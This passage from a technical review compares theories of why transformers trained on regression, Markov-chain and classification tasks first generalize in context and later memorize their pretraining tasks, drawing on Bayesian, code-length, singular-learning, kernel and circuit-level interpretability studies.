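For the earlier prompt with 100 examples from a new slope of 0.9, the memorizing predictor predicts 0.500 and ridge regression predicts 0.898. The fixed blend predicts 0.55, using the worked example's weight of 0.88 on the memorizing predictor. But the prompt is more than a trillion times as probable under the Gaussian prior as under the two stored slopes, so Bayesian updating on the prompt would effectively remove the memorizing predictor and give 0.90. The model is therefore Bayesian about pretraining and within each predictor,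 but the weight it uses to combine the two predictors doesn't depend on the prompt.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that one can't say whether in-context learning is Bayesian without stating assumptions. Assuming inefficient learning and a preference for simplicity, they cautiously conclude that it is approximately Bayesian. This is more testable than choosing a Gaussian prior after seeing that a network matches ridge regression, because their formula restricts how the weights can vary with $T$ and $N$. The formula's success shows that the changes in behaviour are regular enough for a short formula to describe, but not that training compares hypotheses, since any process that slowly trades simplicity for a better fit could produce similar curves.

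### Next-token loss as an Occam objective

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, also connect in-context learning with simplicity, but they locate the connection in the training loss. Occam's razor is the principle that, among explanations that fit the data, the simplest is best. Their argument uses prequential coding, a way to compress a dataset by predicting each item from the ones before it. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the next item needs. For a dataset $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the total is

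$$\text{code length}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}-\log_2 p(z_{i+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_i).$$

This is exactly the loss, in bits, of a network that predicts the next item at every position. Pretraining therefore minimizes the average code length of the prompts. A learner that fits needlessly complex models to its first few examples will predict the next ones badly, which increases the code length.

For instance, suppose an urn contains only red and blue balls and the draws are red, red, red, blue. A learner that uses the observed frequencies would give blue a probability of zero after three reds, so the fourth draw would take infinitely many bits to encode. The rule that adds 1 to each count gives the four draws probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5. Their product is 1/20, so the code length is 4.3 bits.

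Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same architecture in two ways to isolate the effect of the loss. One network predicted new examples, as usual. The other predicted the outputs of examples already in its prompt, so its loss measured only how well it fitted the data it had seen. Both had to compress the prompt into a short vector before receiving the query, so that the second network couldn't look up the answer.

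The tasks were linear regression with three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in which the network predicts the score of a random guess at a hidden eight-digit code. With short prompts, the network trained on new examples made smaller errors on all three tasks, and its advantage was larger on the harder problems. With long prompts, the two networks made about equal errors. In another test, with polynomials, the network trained on old examples used higher powers than the true function contained, a typical sign of overfitting.

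The usual derivation of the posterior predictive already implies this result. In the urn example, the probabilities multiply to 1/20, which is also the probability of the whole sequence when all mixes are equally likely beforehand. More generally, the posterior predictive for the pretraining distribution is the predictor with the shortest expected code length. Training on old examples removes the reason to learn that predictor. The experiment confirms that next-token loss rewards generalization within a prompt, but it cannot distinguish the Occam account from the Bayesian one.

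The preference for simple functions also depends on the pretraining tasks. Panwar and colleagues gave a network the opposite preference by weighting pretraining toward high frequencies. Minimizing next-token loss favors functions that give short codes for the pretraining data, and these functions are simple in the ordinary sense only if the pretraining tasks are too.

In another control, which gave a mixed result, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks on sequences from hidden Markov models but applied the loss only to the second half of each sequence. These networks predicted worse in the first half, as expected without the loss there, but about as well in the second half as networks trained on the whole sequence. If predicting from little data had pushed the networks trained on the whole sequence toward simpler models overall, they might have done better in the second half too.

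A network may also fail to achieve the objective. Elmoznino and colleagues compared the in-context learners with an ordinary neural network trained from scratch on each dataset by gradient descent. The in-context learners were better with few examples, but on Mastermind the ordinary network overtook them when it had enough data. Elmoznino and colleagues call this underfitting and suggest that one forward pass has too little computation, the same limit that depth imposed in the linear case. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, did worse on Mastermind than a rule that predicts each score by its frequency in the prompt, while a small transformer trained on such games did much better.

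Elmoznino and colleagues argue that their account generalizes the Bayesian one. In their view, the Bayesian account explains success on unfamiliar tasks by appealing to a prior that nobody has specified, so it can explain any outcome after the fact. Code length requires no distribution over tasks, and the experimenter controls the learner directly. Their criticism of unspecified priors is fair, but their alternative has a similar gap. Whether a learner will compress a new kind of dataset depends on biases in its architecture and training that the theory doesn't specify. Wurgaft and colleagues go further by assigning a number to the complexity of each predictor before fitting.

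The two papers also mean different things by complexity, although Wurgaft and colleagues describe the papers' conclusions as similar. For Elmoznino and colleagues, the simple object is the model the network infers from one prompt, such as a straight line through the examples. For Wurgaft and colleagues, it is the whole procedure that turns prompts into predictions, such as ridge regression as opposed to a search through stored tasks.

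Only the second kind of simplicity can explain the behaviour above the task-diversity threshold. The memorizing predictor still gives the pretraining prompts a shorter code than ridge regression does there, so its next-token loss is lower. A complete description of the data would also have to include the learner itself, with its table of tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this extra term, but argue that training on many datasets keeps the learner simple because it cannot memorize just one. However, a learner can store thousands of tasks, and the next-token loss does not include the size of that table. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that future work could add an outer level of training to minimize the learner's complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that ordinary training already favours simpler learners, and leave open how gradient descent produces this preference.

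## Theories that derive the shift from how networks learn

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues describes when a network moves from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one. But its parameters are fitted to the networks' outputs, and it assumes a preference for simplicity without explaining it. Two other theories aim to explain the shift without fitting parameters in this way. One starts from the shape of the loss around each solution, and the other replaces the transformer with a simpler learner whose progress can be calculated.

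### Training paths that bend toward ridge regression

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the eight-dimensional test bed. Prompts had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.125. The number of pretraining tasks ranged from 1 to $2^{15}$, and another network received a new task with every prompt. Each set of tasks contained all the smaller sets, so almost every network trained on the same first task. All runs started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 prompts per step.

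At about 2,200 points in each run, the researchers recorded the network's predictions on 512 prompts from the shared task. Each prompt had 16 predictions, so each snapshot was a list of 8,192 numbers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, to the snapshots from all runs together. They left the two ideal predictors out of this analysis and projected them onto the resulting directions afterward. The second direction roughly separated ridge regression from the memorizing predictors.

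With very few tasks, the training path ran straight to the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks rose, the path bent further toward ridge regression before turning away. With 362 tasks or more, it went to ridge regression and stayed there. The prompts came from a task the networks had trained on, so the detour affects their answers to familiar tasks as well as new ones.

Such pictures can mislead, because the first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points under this kind of analysis. Carroll and colleagues trust the bend because it coincides with the point in training where the error on new tasks, measured independently, is lowest.

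### The local learning coefficient

To explain the detour, they use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights can give the same function. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts how many directions in weight space a solution uses. Lau and colleagues provided a practical way to estimate it.

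More exactly, the local learning coefficient $c$ describes the volume of weight settings near a solution that have a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, this volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{c}$, up to logarithmic factors. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, these settings form an interval of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $c=1/2$. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter around its minimum and gives $c=1/4$. The linear-attention layer with one input variable had two weights, $a$ and $b$, and a loss proportional to $(ab-\eta)^2$. The loss is at its minimum everywhere on the curve $ab=\eta$, so $c=1/2$, as if the layer had one weight. In general, $c$ is at most half the number of weights.

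A transformer has too many weights for such a calculation. Carroll and colleagues instead ran noisy gradient descent from the trained weights, with a weak pull back toward them, and measured how far the loss rose on average. If small changes in many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, the average rise is small and the estimate of $c$ is low.

### Comparing two solutions by free energy

The coefficient matters because it determines how much posterior probability a solution receives. Suppose that a Bayesian holds a prior over the network's weights and updates it on $P$ training prompts. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of the prior-weighted likelihood, added up over all weights near it, so a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability. For large $P$,

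$$\text{free energy}\approx P\,\ell+c\log P,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average negative log-likelihood per prompt. After $P$ prompts, the data can tell apart losses that differ by about $1/P$. The posterior around the solution therefore covers a volume of about $P^{-c}$, and minus the logarithm of this volume is $c\log P$.

Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log-odds of memorizing:

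$$\log\frac{\text{probability of memorizing}}{\text{probability of generalizing}}\approx P\,\Delta\ell-\Delta c\,\log P.$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is, and $\Delta c$ is how much higher its coefficient is. If both are positive, the simpler solution is favored at first, because $\log P$ is large relative to $P\,\Delta\ell$, and the memorizing solution is favored later. With $\Delta\ell=0.001$ and $\Delta c=100$, the switch happens at about 1.4 million prompts.

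Carroll and colleagues use this to predict three kinds of training run.

| Task diversity | Memorizing solution compared with ridge regression | Expected path | Number of tasks where they saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower coefficient | Straight to memorizing | 1 to 4 |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher coefficient | Ridge regression first, then memorizing | 16 to 128 |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher coefficient | Ridge regression, with no departure during training | 362 or more |

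Between these ranges, networks trained on 6 or 8 tasks improved only partly on new tasks before getting worse, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended up between the two predictors.

The measurements support part of this explanation. The loss gap between the ideal predictors narrowed as tasks were added. For networks that ended up memorizing, the estimated coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. Both coefficients were estimated from trained transformers, because a formula such as ridge regression has no weights to disturb.

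Other parts remain untested. The estimated coefficient levelled off above 32 tasks instead of continuing to rise, possibly because the networks only approximated the memorizing predictor. Nobody has measured the memorizing solution's coefficient at high task diversity, because no network in the study reached that solution. During training with moderately many tasks, the coefficient jumped at about the time networks began to memorize, but Carroll and colleagues found no clear sign of a jump closer to the threshold.

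### How far Bayesian statistics can stand in for gradient descent

The formula describes a posterior over weights, whereas a training run updates a single set of weights using noisy gradients. Carroll and colleagues say their theory resembles this Bayesian process only qualitatively, and the true principle behind training is still unknown. They use the formula for the order of events and don't calculate when a network should change.

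Taken literally, the formula would give the wrong timing. By the same rough estimate for the network of Raventós and colleagues, knowing 362 stored tasks would save a Bayesian about 12 nats (18 bits) per prompt. The coefficient gap can be at most 1.3 million, half the number of weights. Even at that maximum, the log-odds would favour memorizing after about 1.5 million prompts, or 1,500 training steps. The network was still close to ridge regression after 150,000 steps. Terms the formula omits could shift the estimate, but probably not by a factor of 100.

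A posterior would also switch too suddenly to match the networks, which shift gradually from one predictor to the other over thousands of steps. In the example with a crossover at 1.4 million prompts, the odds would go from about 7 to 1 against memorizing to 7 to 1 in favour within about 4,000 prompts.

The task-diversity threshold is a further problem, since the formula predicts that every finite set of tasks eventually favours memorizing. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why their networks stayed at ridge regression:

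- The network may lack the capacity to memorize accurately enough. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds, but 362 tasks contain only 2,896 numbers, far fewer than the network's weights.
- Training may have been too short. However, with 362 tasks the error on new tasks was lowest at about 28,000 steps, which left plenty of time for a change.
- The network may lose its ability to change. The estimated coefficient fell late in training in all but the least diverse runs, and Hoogland and colleagues (2024) had found that many weights in a similar network shrink to zero at about that stage.

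They reach no firm conclusion, but they suggest a different reading of the dispute over the word "non-Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues applied it to how a network answers prompts. The threshold may instead be an example of non-Bayesian pretraining, in which gradient descent fails to follow the posterior over weights.

### A learner with fixed features

Turnbull and Simon avoid this gap between theory and training by studying kernel regression, which is easier to analyze. It predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to every training input, measured by a fixed function called a kernel. Here, each input is an entire prompt, including the query. With five-dimensional data points and seven examples, a prompt contains 47 numbers. Unlike a transformer, kernel regression doesn't learn new internal features, so any generalization has to come from the fixed kernel.

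Its target is the memorizing predictor, because that is the average output given the prompt in pretraining. One can write this target as a sum of components, each a polynomial in the numbers of the prompt. After $P$ training prompts, the learner has on average picked up a fraction

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+\zeta}$$

of component $i$. The kernel fixes $s_i$, and the threshold $\zeta$ falls as $P$ grows. This has the same form as the factor by which ridge regression shrinks each direction. The fractions of all components, useful or not, add up to at most $P$, so the learner has a limited budget.

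For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, $s_i$ is larger for polynomials of lower degree, so the learner picks up simple components first. This explains, at least for this learner, the simplicity bias that the fitted model assumes. The learner has to use its budget on roughly $n^2d^2/2$ quadratic components, which contribute nothing to the target, before it reaches the important components of degree three. In the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues, that would take about 8,000 prompts.

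### Why a low-degree part of the memorizing predictor generalizes

A case with one input variable shows how part of the memorizing predictor can generalize. Suppose that the stored slopes are 1 and −1, equally probable, and the noise variance is 1. The earlier formula for the memorizing predictor then reduces to

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\tanh(X^\top y).$$

For prompts of ten examples with standard Gaussian inputs, the best approximation proportional to $X^\top y$ is $X^\top y/13$. Multiplying it by the query gives an expression of degree three, since each term contains an output, an input and the query. The table compares the estimated slopes for prompts with $X^\top X=10$ whose noise averages to zero.

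| True slope | Degree-three part | Ridge regression | Memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stored) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The degree-three part follows the new slope because it is linear in $X^\top y$. The components that bend the line into the $\tanh$ curve move the answer toward the one a stored slope would give. They improve predictions on the pretraining tasks, so a learner that trains long enough will acquire them.

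The coefficient of the degree-three part comes from averaging over pretraining prompts, because part of the contribution from the higher powers in the series for $\tanh$ also looks linear in $X^\top y$. Cutting off the series after its first term would miss this contribution and give a slope of 5 for the new task instead of 0.38.

The same averaging explains how polynomial degree relates to the statistics of the tasks. A component's coefficient is the component times the true output, averaged over pretraining. Each factor of $X^\top y$ is on average $n$ times the task vector, and the output adds one more factor of the task vector. Degree three therefore involves products of two task weights, degree five products of three, and degree seven products of four. After removing what lower degrees explain, these correspond to covariance, skewness and kurtosis. This is why the generalizing predictor,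 which has a Gaussian prior, roughly stops at degree three.

This gives three phases of learning. The learner first answers with the mean $\mu$ of the pretraining tasks. When it has learned the degree-three components, its estimate, for equal task variances and little noise, is approximately

$$\hat w=\mu+\frac{X^\top y-n\mu}{n+d+1}.$$

In the final phase, the higher-degree components turn this into the memorizing predictor.

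For tasks with mean zero, the second phase is the gradient step that is best for a single linear-attention layer, with or without noise. With eight dimensions and 16 examples, that step had about eleven times the error of ridge regression, so the "approximately" in the theory allows for a large error. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues came much closer to ridge regression than a degree-three polynomial can.

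Turnbull and Simon acknowledge that the degree-three part recovers, on average, only a fraction $n/(n+d+1)$ of a new task, or 64% in this set-up. Adding a particular degree-five component, which corrects for the inputs in the prompt, would raise this to 85%. They conjecture that when the tasks have little skewness, transformers often learn this component earlier than a kernel would.

### Why a single linear-attention layer cannot memorize

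A single linear-attention layer cannot go past the second phase. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) shows that the layer, in its usual simplified form, predicts $x^\top\Gamma X^\top y$ for a fixed matrix $\Gamma$. Doubling every output in the prompt therefore doubles the prediction. The memorizing predictor averages over stored tasks, so its answer can never exceed the largest answer that a stored task would give. Training can change $\Gamma$, which may make the layer better or worse on new tasks, but no choice of $\Gamma$ produces the memorizing predictor, so the layer cannot show transience.

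This limits what the most precise theories of in-context learning can explain. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu et al., 2025) analyzes such a layer in the limit of many dimensions. Takanami and colleagues credit this theory with predicting overall performance and reproducing double descent, in which the error rises to a peak and then falls again as the amount of data grows. A theory of this layer can describe how the generalizing solution arises and how well it works, but not how it is later replaced.

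The layer keeps some trace of its pretraining tasks. Takanami and colleagues study tasks that all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. With long prompts and enough data, the trained layer estimates the task from $X^\top y$ and projects the estimate onto that subspace. The finite pretraining data also adds noise to the prediction, and part of this noise is smaller for prompts from pretraining tasks than for prompts from new ones. This part depends on the pretraining tasks through their second moments, so the layer retains information about which directions were common but not about the individual tasks. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but its results closely match simulations.

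### Theory against experiment

Turnbull and Simon tested their theory on a problem with five dimensions, seven examples per prompt and 16 tasks. The theory predicts that, as the number of training prompts grows, the error on pretraining tasks always falls, while the error on new tasks reaches a minimum near the error of ridge regression and then rises to that of the memorizing predictor. Measurements with up to 50,000 training prompts matched the predicted curves well. The curves continue to $10^{12}$ prompts, so most of the memorizing phase in this test was predicted but not measured.

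This test also made the second phase look better than it would in general, because the inputs of each prompt had been rescaled so that $X^\top X$ was always the same. Ridge regression then multiplies $X^\top y$ by the same constant for every prompt, so a degree-three polynomial can match it exactly.

To reach the memorizing phase, they used a random-feature network, which has a frozen random first layer and a trainable second layer. This network approximates kernel regression but can train on far more data. With four dimensions, five examples and eight tasks, its error on new tasks fell between $10^5$ and $10^6$ training prompts, as it learned the degree-three component. The error rose again after about $10^7$ prompts, when a degree-five component began to appear, so the network showed transience without learning any features.

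Another experiment, in eight dimensions, varied the number of tasks. With up to four tasks, the random-feature network did about as badly on new tasks as the memorizing predictor. Adding more tasks improved its performance until there were about 64. This resembles the effect of task diversity in transformers. But training stopped once the network was close to the best degree-three solution, so the experiment does not show whether more tasks prevent the network from memorizing later in training.

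The theory relies on approximations that Turnbull and Simon have checked numerically but not proved in general. Its error predictions were also inaccurate for one-dimensional tasks.

### Whether the number of tasks matters

If memorization works through skewness, kurtosis and higher statistics, removing these should delay it even when the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with 256 tasks, eight dimensions and 16 examples. They prepared three sets of tasks, all with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. In two of the sets, they paired every task $w$ with its opposite $-w$, which removes all skewness, and then adjusted the kurtosis numerically.

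| Set of 256 tasks | Overall size of the excess kurtosis | Behaviour over 300,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian draws, rescaled | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalized, then memorized |
| Opposite pairs, kurtosis reduced to 30% | 2.4 | Generalized for longer |
| Opposite pairs, kurtosis removed | Below 0.002 | Generalized throughout |

The cleanest comparison is between the two paired sets, because the ordinary set also differs from them in skewness. This comparison shows that the number of tasks alone does not determine when a transformer starts to memorize.

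Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks doesn't matter, only how Gaussian they are. An experiment with only four tasks in three dimensions supports the claim about number. They chose tasks with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Four such tasks must form a regular tetrahedron, such as $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. With prompts of 96 examples, a random-feature network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after more than 800 million prompts.

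However, these four tasks are far from Gaussian. The product of the three weights is 1 for every task, so the set is strongly skewed. The covariance seems to determine whether a network can generalize at all, and the higher-order statistics affect when it stops generalizing.

The number of tasks also limits how Gaussian a set can be. When $T$ tasks are drawn at random, each deviation from the Gaussian shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, which is why more tasks usually help. In eight dimensions, even a carefully chosen set needs at least 45 tasks to match the Gaussian's moments up to the fourth. A quadratic polynomial in eight dimensions has 45 coefficients, so for any 44 tasks there is a non-zero quadratic that vanishes on all of them. Its square is a fourth-degree polynomial whose average is zero over those tasks but positive for a Gaussian.

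### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Both theories, like the strategy-weighting account of Wurgaft and colleagues, predict that networks generalize first and memorize later, that a larger number of randomly drawn tasks delays this change, and that training on any finite set of tasks should in principle end in memorization. The three accounts differ in how they define simplicity, how the change depends on complexity, and what path the network takes from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one.

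In the compressed code of Wurgaft and colleagues, memorizing requires a table of tasks, even if the table is small. The local learning coefficient measures complexity in the transformer itself, where it was lower for one or a few stored tasks than for ridge regression. This measure may help explain the classification runs in which code length gave too little weight to memorization. The kernel theory gives another reason why networks trained on few tasks do not generalize. Eight or fewer tasks cannot vary around their mean in all eight dimensions, so the degree-three part cannot depend on at least one direction. This fits the results of Carroll and colleagues, whose networks improved only partly on new tasks after pretraining on 6 or 8 tasks, and much more after 16.

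The accounts also differ in how the timing of the crossover depends on the complexity gap. Doubling the gap slightly more than doubles the number of prompts before the crossover in the free-energy formula, but quadruples the crossover time in the fitted model if $\alpha=0.5$. Testing this would require separate estimates of both gaps, including the coefficient of a memorizing solution at high task diversity.

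The experiment with adjusted kurtosis already casts doubt on the fitted model. Ridge regression has the same average loss on all three sets because they share a mean and covariance. The memorizing predictors also have similar losses, so the loss gap should barely change. The table of tasks is no longer for opposite pairs than for ordinary draws, and a good compressor could shorten it by storing only one task from each pair. With the same parameters for every set, the formula would therefore predict crossovers at about the same time, or earlier for the paired sets, but the transformers trained on paired tasks memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues did not study such sets. Fitting their model to these runs would show whether a different measure of complexity could correct its prediction.

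The free-energy account could still be consistent with the result if memorizing the paired tasks requires a solution with a higher local learning coefficient. Testing this would require training the network on each set of tasks until it memorizes them, then comparing the estimated coefficients.

A more direct test would track how the components of a transformer's predictions change during training. In a weighted average of the two predictors, every component that distinguishes them moves the same fraction of the way toward its memorizing value at any given time. The kernel theory instead predicts that components of degree five appear before those of degree seven. Turnbull and Simon tracked such components in a random-feature network, but for transformers they report only errors. If a transformer's components rose together, the kernel theory's order of learning would not carry over to it.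 If they appeared one after another, a single weight could not describe the change, even if it fitted the average error well.

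## Measurements inside the network

Suppose a network's answer always lies 30% of the way from the generalizing predictor's answer to the memorizing predictor's. The network might contain a separate mechanism for each predictor and mix their outputs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, or it might contain a single mechanism that computes the intermediate answer directly. Both designs would produce the same outputs, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network or changing its parts. If the mechanisms are separate, disabling one should leave the other roughly intact.

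Probing is one of three main methods for measuring what happens inside a network. Akyürek and colleagues used it to recover $X^\top y$ from hidden vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, if a hidden vector contains two numbers, a probe can recover their difference even if later layers only add them.

Ablation disables a component, often by replacing its output with an average over many prompts, and measures how much the predictions change. A variant called patching inserts the component's output from a different prompt. Another method tracks which tokens each attention head attends to during training, which shows when a mechanism might have formed.

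Many of these studies look for an induction head, a mechanism that continues "A B … A" with B. A head in one layer copies information about each token into the token after it. A head in a later layer attends to tokens whose stored predecessor matches the current token, and copies information from them to help predict the next token.

### Circuits for four strategies

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, applied all three methods to networks trained on Markov chains. Their transformer had roughly 90,000 weights, with hidden vectors of length 64 and two layers, each containing one attention head and a feed-forward network. Each chain had ten states, and the network received sequences of 256 states from a fixed set of $T$ chains.

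The reference predictors were Bayesian versions of Park and colleagues' four strategies. The unigram versions ignore the order of the states when computing the likelihood.

Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections and ablated them one at a time to find the mechanism behind each strategy. They kept the connections that mattered most, then ablated all the others together to check that the remaining circuit was enough.

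| Strategy | First attention layer | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Averages over the sequence | A feed-forward network turns the state frequencies into a prediction |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages over the sequence | Both feed-forward networks use the frequencies and the current state to recall a stored chain |
| Bigram inference | Looks at the previous state | The second attention layer completes an induction head |
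| Bigram retrieval | Looks at the previous state | The second attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feed-forward network recalls a stored chain |

In the circuit for bigram retrieval, the first feed-forward network $\phi$ turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second feed-forward network $\rho$ combines the average with the current state:

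$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad\text{prediction}=\rho(v,s_n).$$

This is the same form as the uniform-attention transformer in Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem. The function $\phi$ has to be nonlinear. If it only added a vector for each member of a pair, the average would be the same for ABABABABA and AABBAABBA, even though the first sequence changes state at every step and the second at every other step. This is because each state appears as the first member of a pair equally often in both sequences, and likewise as the second member.

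Gibson and colleagues call $v$ a task vector and tested its role by patching. They took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted from the current state of the second sequence but used the transition probabilities of the first chain, so the vector controls which chain the network applies.

Gibson and colleagues also trained linear probes on the task vector. When the number of chains was small enough for the vector's length, the probes recovered the chain's identity well. They recovered the sequence's transition frequencies no better than expected from a vector built only to identify the chain. The researchers conclude that the vector represents the posterior over stored chains. These findings are unusually direct evidence for the Bayesian explanation because they concern an intermediate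 result as well as the output. But patching replaces the whole vector, so it doesn't prove that the network uses the part that the probes read.

The sparse circuit for bigram retrieval also reproduced the network's output poorly at 64 and 128 chains, where a close match required many more connections. Patching still worked with that many chains, so the general form of the mechanism seems right, but its parts depend on one another more than the diagram shows.

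### A race between memorizing and generalizing

The circuit that forms depends on the number of chains. All the networks began with unigram inference. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to unigram retrieval and then gradually to bigram retrieval. With more chains, they abruptly formed an induction head.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, had already proposed that such a switch depends on which mechanism learns faster. Their transformer had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network of width 512. Each prompt contained 100 items with binary labels, then a query that repeated one of the items. Pretraining used a fixed set of item-label pairs, so the network could either memorize the labels or copy the query's label from the prompt. It memorized with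 fewer than about 10,000 pairs and copied with more.

To explain the switch, they built a simplified model in which the feed-forward network memorizes and the attention layer copies. Each part produces log-odds for the label, and the model adds them. The attention layer has just two trainable numbers, a strength $a$ for the labels and a strength $b$ for the match between items. Early in training, with $n$ items in the prompt,

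$$\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{n}\,a\,e^{b},$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average probability that the feed-forward network alone gives to the wrong label. The equation for $a$ contains the same factor $p_{\text{wrong}}/n$. As the feed-forward network memorizes, $p_{\text{wrong}}$ falls toward zero and the attention layer has less and less to learn from. If memorization finishes first, copying never develops.

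The time to learn copying is proportional to the prompt length $n$. In separate experiments, the time to memorize grew roughly as $T^{0.7}$. Setting these times equal predicts that the threshold value of $T$ grows as $n^{1/0.7} \approx n^{1.43}$, so doubling the prompt length should raise the threshold about 2.7-fold. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer.

The model also predicts that small differences in the starting value of $b$ have an exponentially large effect on how long copying takes to appear. Near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random starting weights should therefore learn to copy either fairly soon or never. About 250 training runs showed this split.

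Limited capacity cannot explain the switch here, since the feed-forward network could memorize far more than 10,000 labels. The evidence that memorizing and copying are independent is less direct. Nguyen and Reddy assumed this independence in the simplified model and checked the model's predictions, instead of disabling one part of the trained transformer.

Even if the parts are independent, adding log-odds differs from taking a weighted average of predictions. Suppose memory and the prompt each give the same label a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Any weighted average of the two is 0.9, but adding the log-odds multiplies the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. This model therefore supports the idea of two mechanisms, but not the mixing formula of Wurgaft and colleagues.

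Gibson and colleagues tested the idea of a race by changing the speed of each side. They slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, without changing how the network computes its output, and the threshold of 94 chains roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by giving the second feed-forward network the true identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

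The slowed-down networks are a problem for the fitted model of Wurgaft and colleagues. Slowing one part of the network does not change the loss or code length of any ideal predictor, so with fixed parameters their formula predicts no shift. Refitting the parameters might reproduce the shift but would not explain it. Gibson and colleagues do describe the output as a weighted average of two circuits' predictions, with more weight on the circuit that currently predicts better. They offer this as an intuition, and their experiments test the race rather than the averaging.

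### A limit on what the network can store

Above 94 chains, bigram retrieval could still replace the induction head later in training, after a delay that grew steeply with the number of chains, $T$. Gibson and colleagues fitted the delay with a curve proportional to $(7000-T)^{-2}$, plus an offset, so the fitted delay becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating the share of chains that networks memorized gave a similar limit of about 5,000.

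If this extrapolation is right, generalization is permanent above the limit. That would contradict the fitted model and the free-energy formula, which both imply that any finite set of tasks eventually favours memorizing. But both assume the network can store every task accurately, and a small network may not be able to. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, about seven times the number of weights in this network. Capacity is therefore a more plausible limit here than in the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues, which had far fewer numbers to store.

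Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified version of the retrieval circuit to find what determined the limit. It depended mostly on the length of the task vector and the depth of the network that decodes it. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the network that encodes the pairs made little difference.

### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that competing strategies can use the same components. They reused the handwritten characters from their 2023 experiments with a smaller transformer, which had two attention layers with eight heads each, hidden vectors of length 64 and no feed-forward networks. Each prompt contained a query and two labelled images, one of which showed the query's character. Each of the 12,800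 characters again had a fixed label.

As before, the network first learned to copy labels from the prompt and later stopped. Its final strategy was to use memory to choose among the labels in the prompt. It chose correctly 98.7% of the time when the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, and did little better than chance when that label was missing.

Singh and colleagues then swapped weights between stages of the same training run. Giving earlier networks the second layer from the end of training hardly changed their behaviour, except in networks from the very start. When they froze the first layer, the network kept the strategy it had at that stage, even as they updated the second layer. The change of strategy therefore happens in the first layer, while both strategies use nearly the same second layer.

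The attention patterns suggest that while the network copies, the first layer adds information about the preceding image to each label, and the second layer attends to a label whose image matches the query. Later, the first layer seems to attend to the label itself, and the second layer to the label that belongs to the query's character.

Sharing a layer can also help a network learn the strategy it eventually abandons. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that only copying could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training. A second layer from a network trained on prompts where copying could not help also worked, but only if they took it from the middle of training, after about 10 to 32 million prompts. Layers from later in training had presumably become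 too specialized.

They summarize these interactions in a small model with four trainable vectors. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the memory-based strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The loss is

$$(E_{\text{copy}}+\mu)\,E_{\text{memory}}+\alpha\,\|a\|^2\|d\|^2,$$

where each $E$ measures how far a strategy's vectors are from their ideal values. Both strategies benefit from learning $b$ and $c$, which stand for the shared layer. The last term makes $a$ and $d$ compete. In simulations, $d$ was longer than $a$ and so took longer to learn, which let copying appear first. With $\mu>0$, only the memory-based strategy can bring the loss to zero, so copying later fades.

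The model suggests that copying should last if it is as accurate as memory ($\mu=0$). Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query. Copying then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

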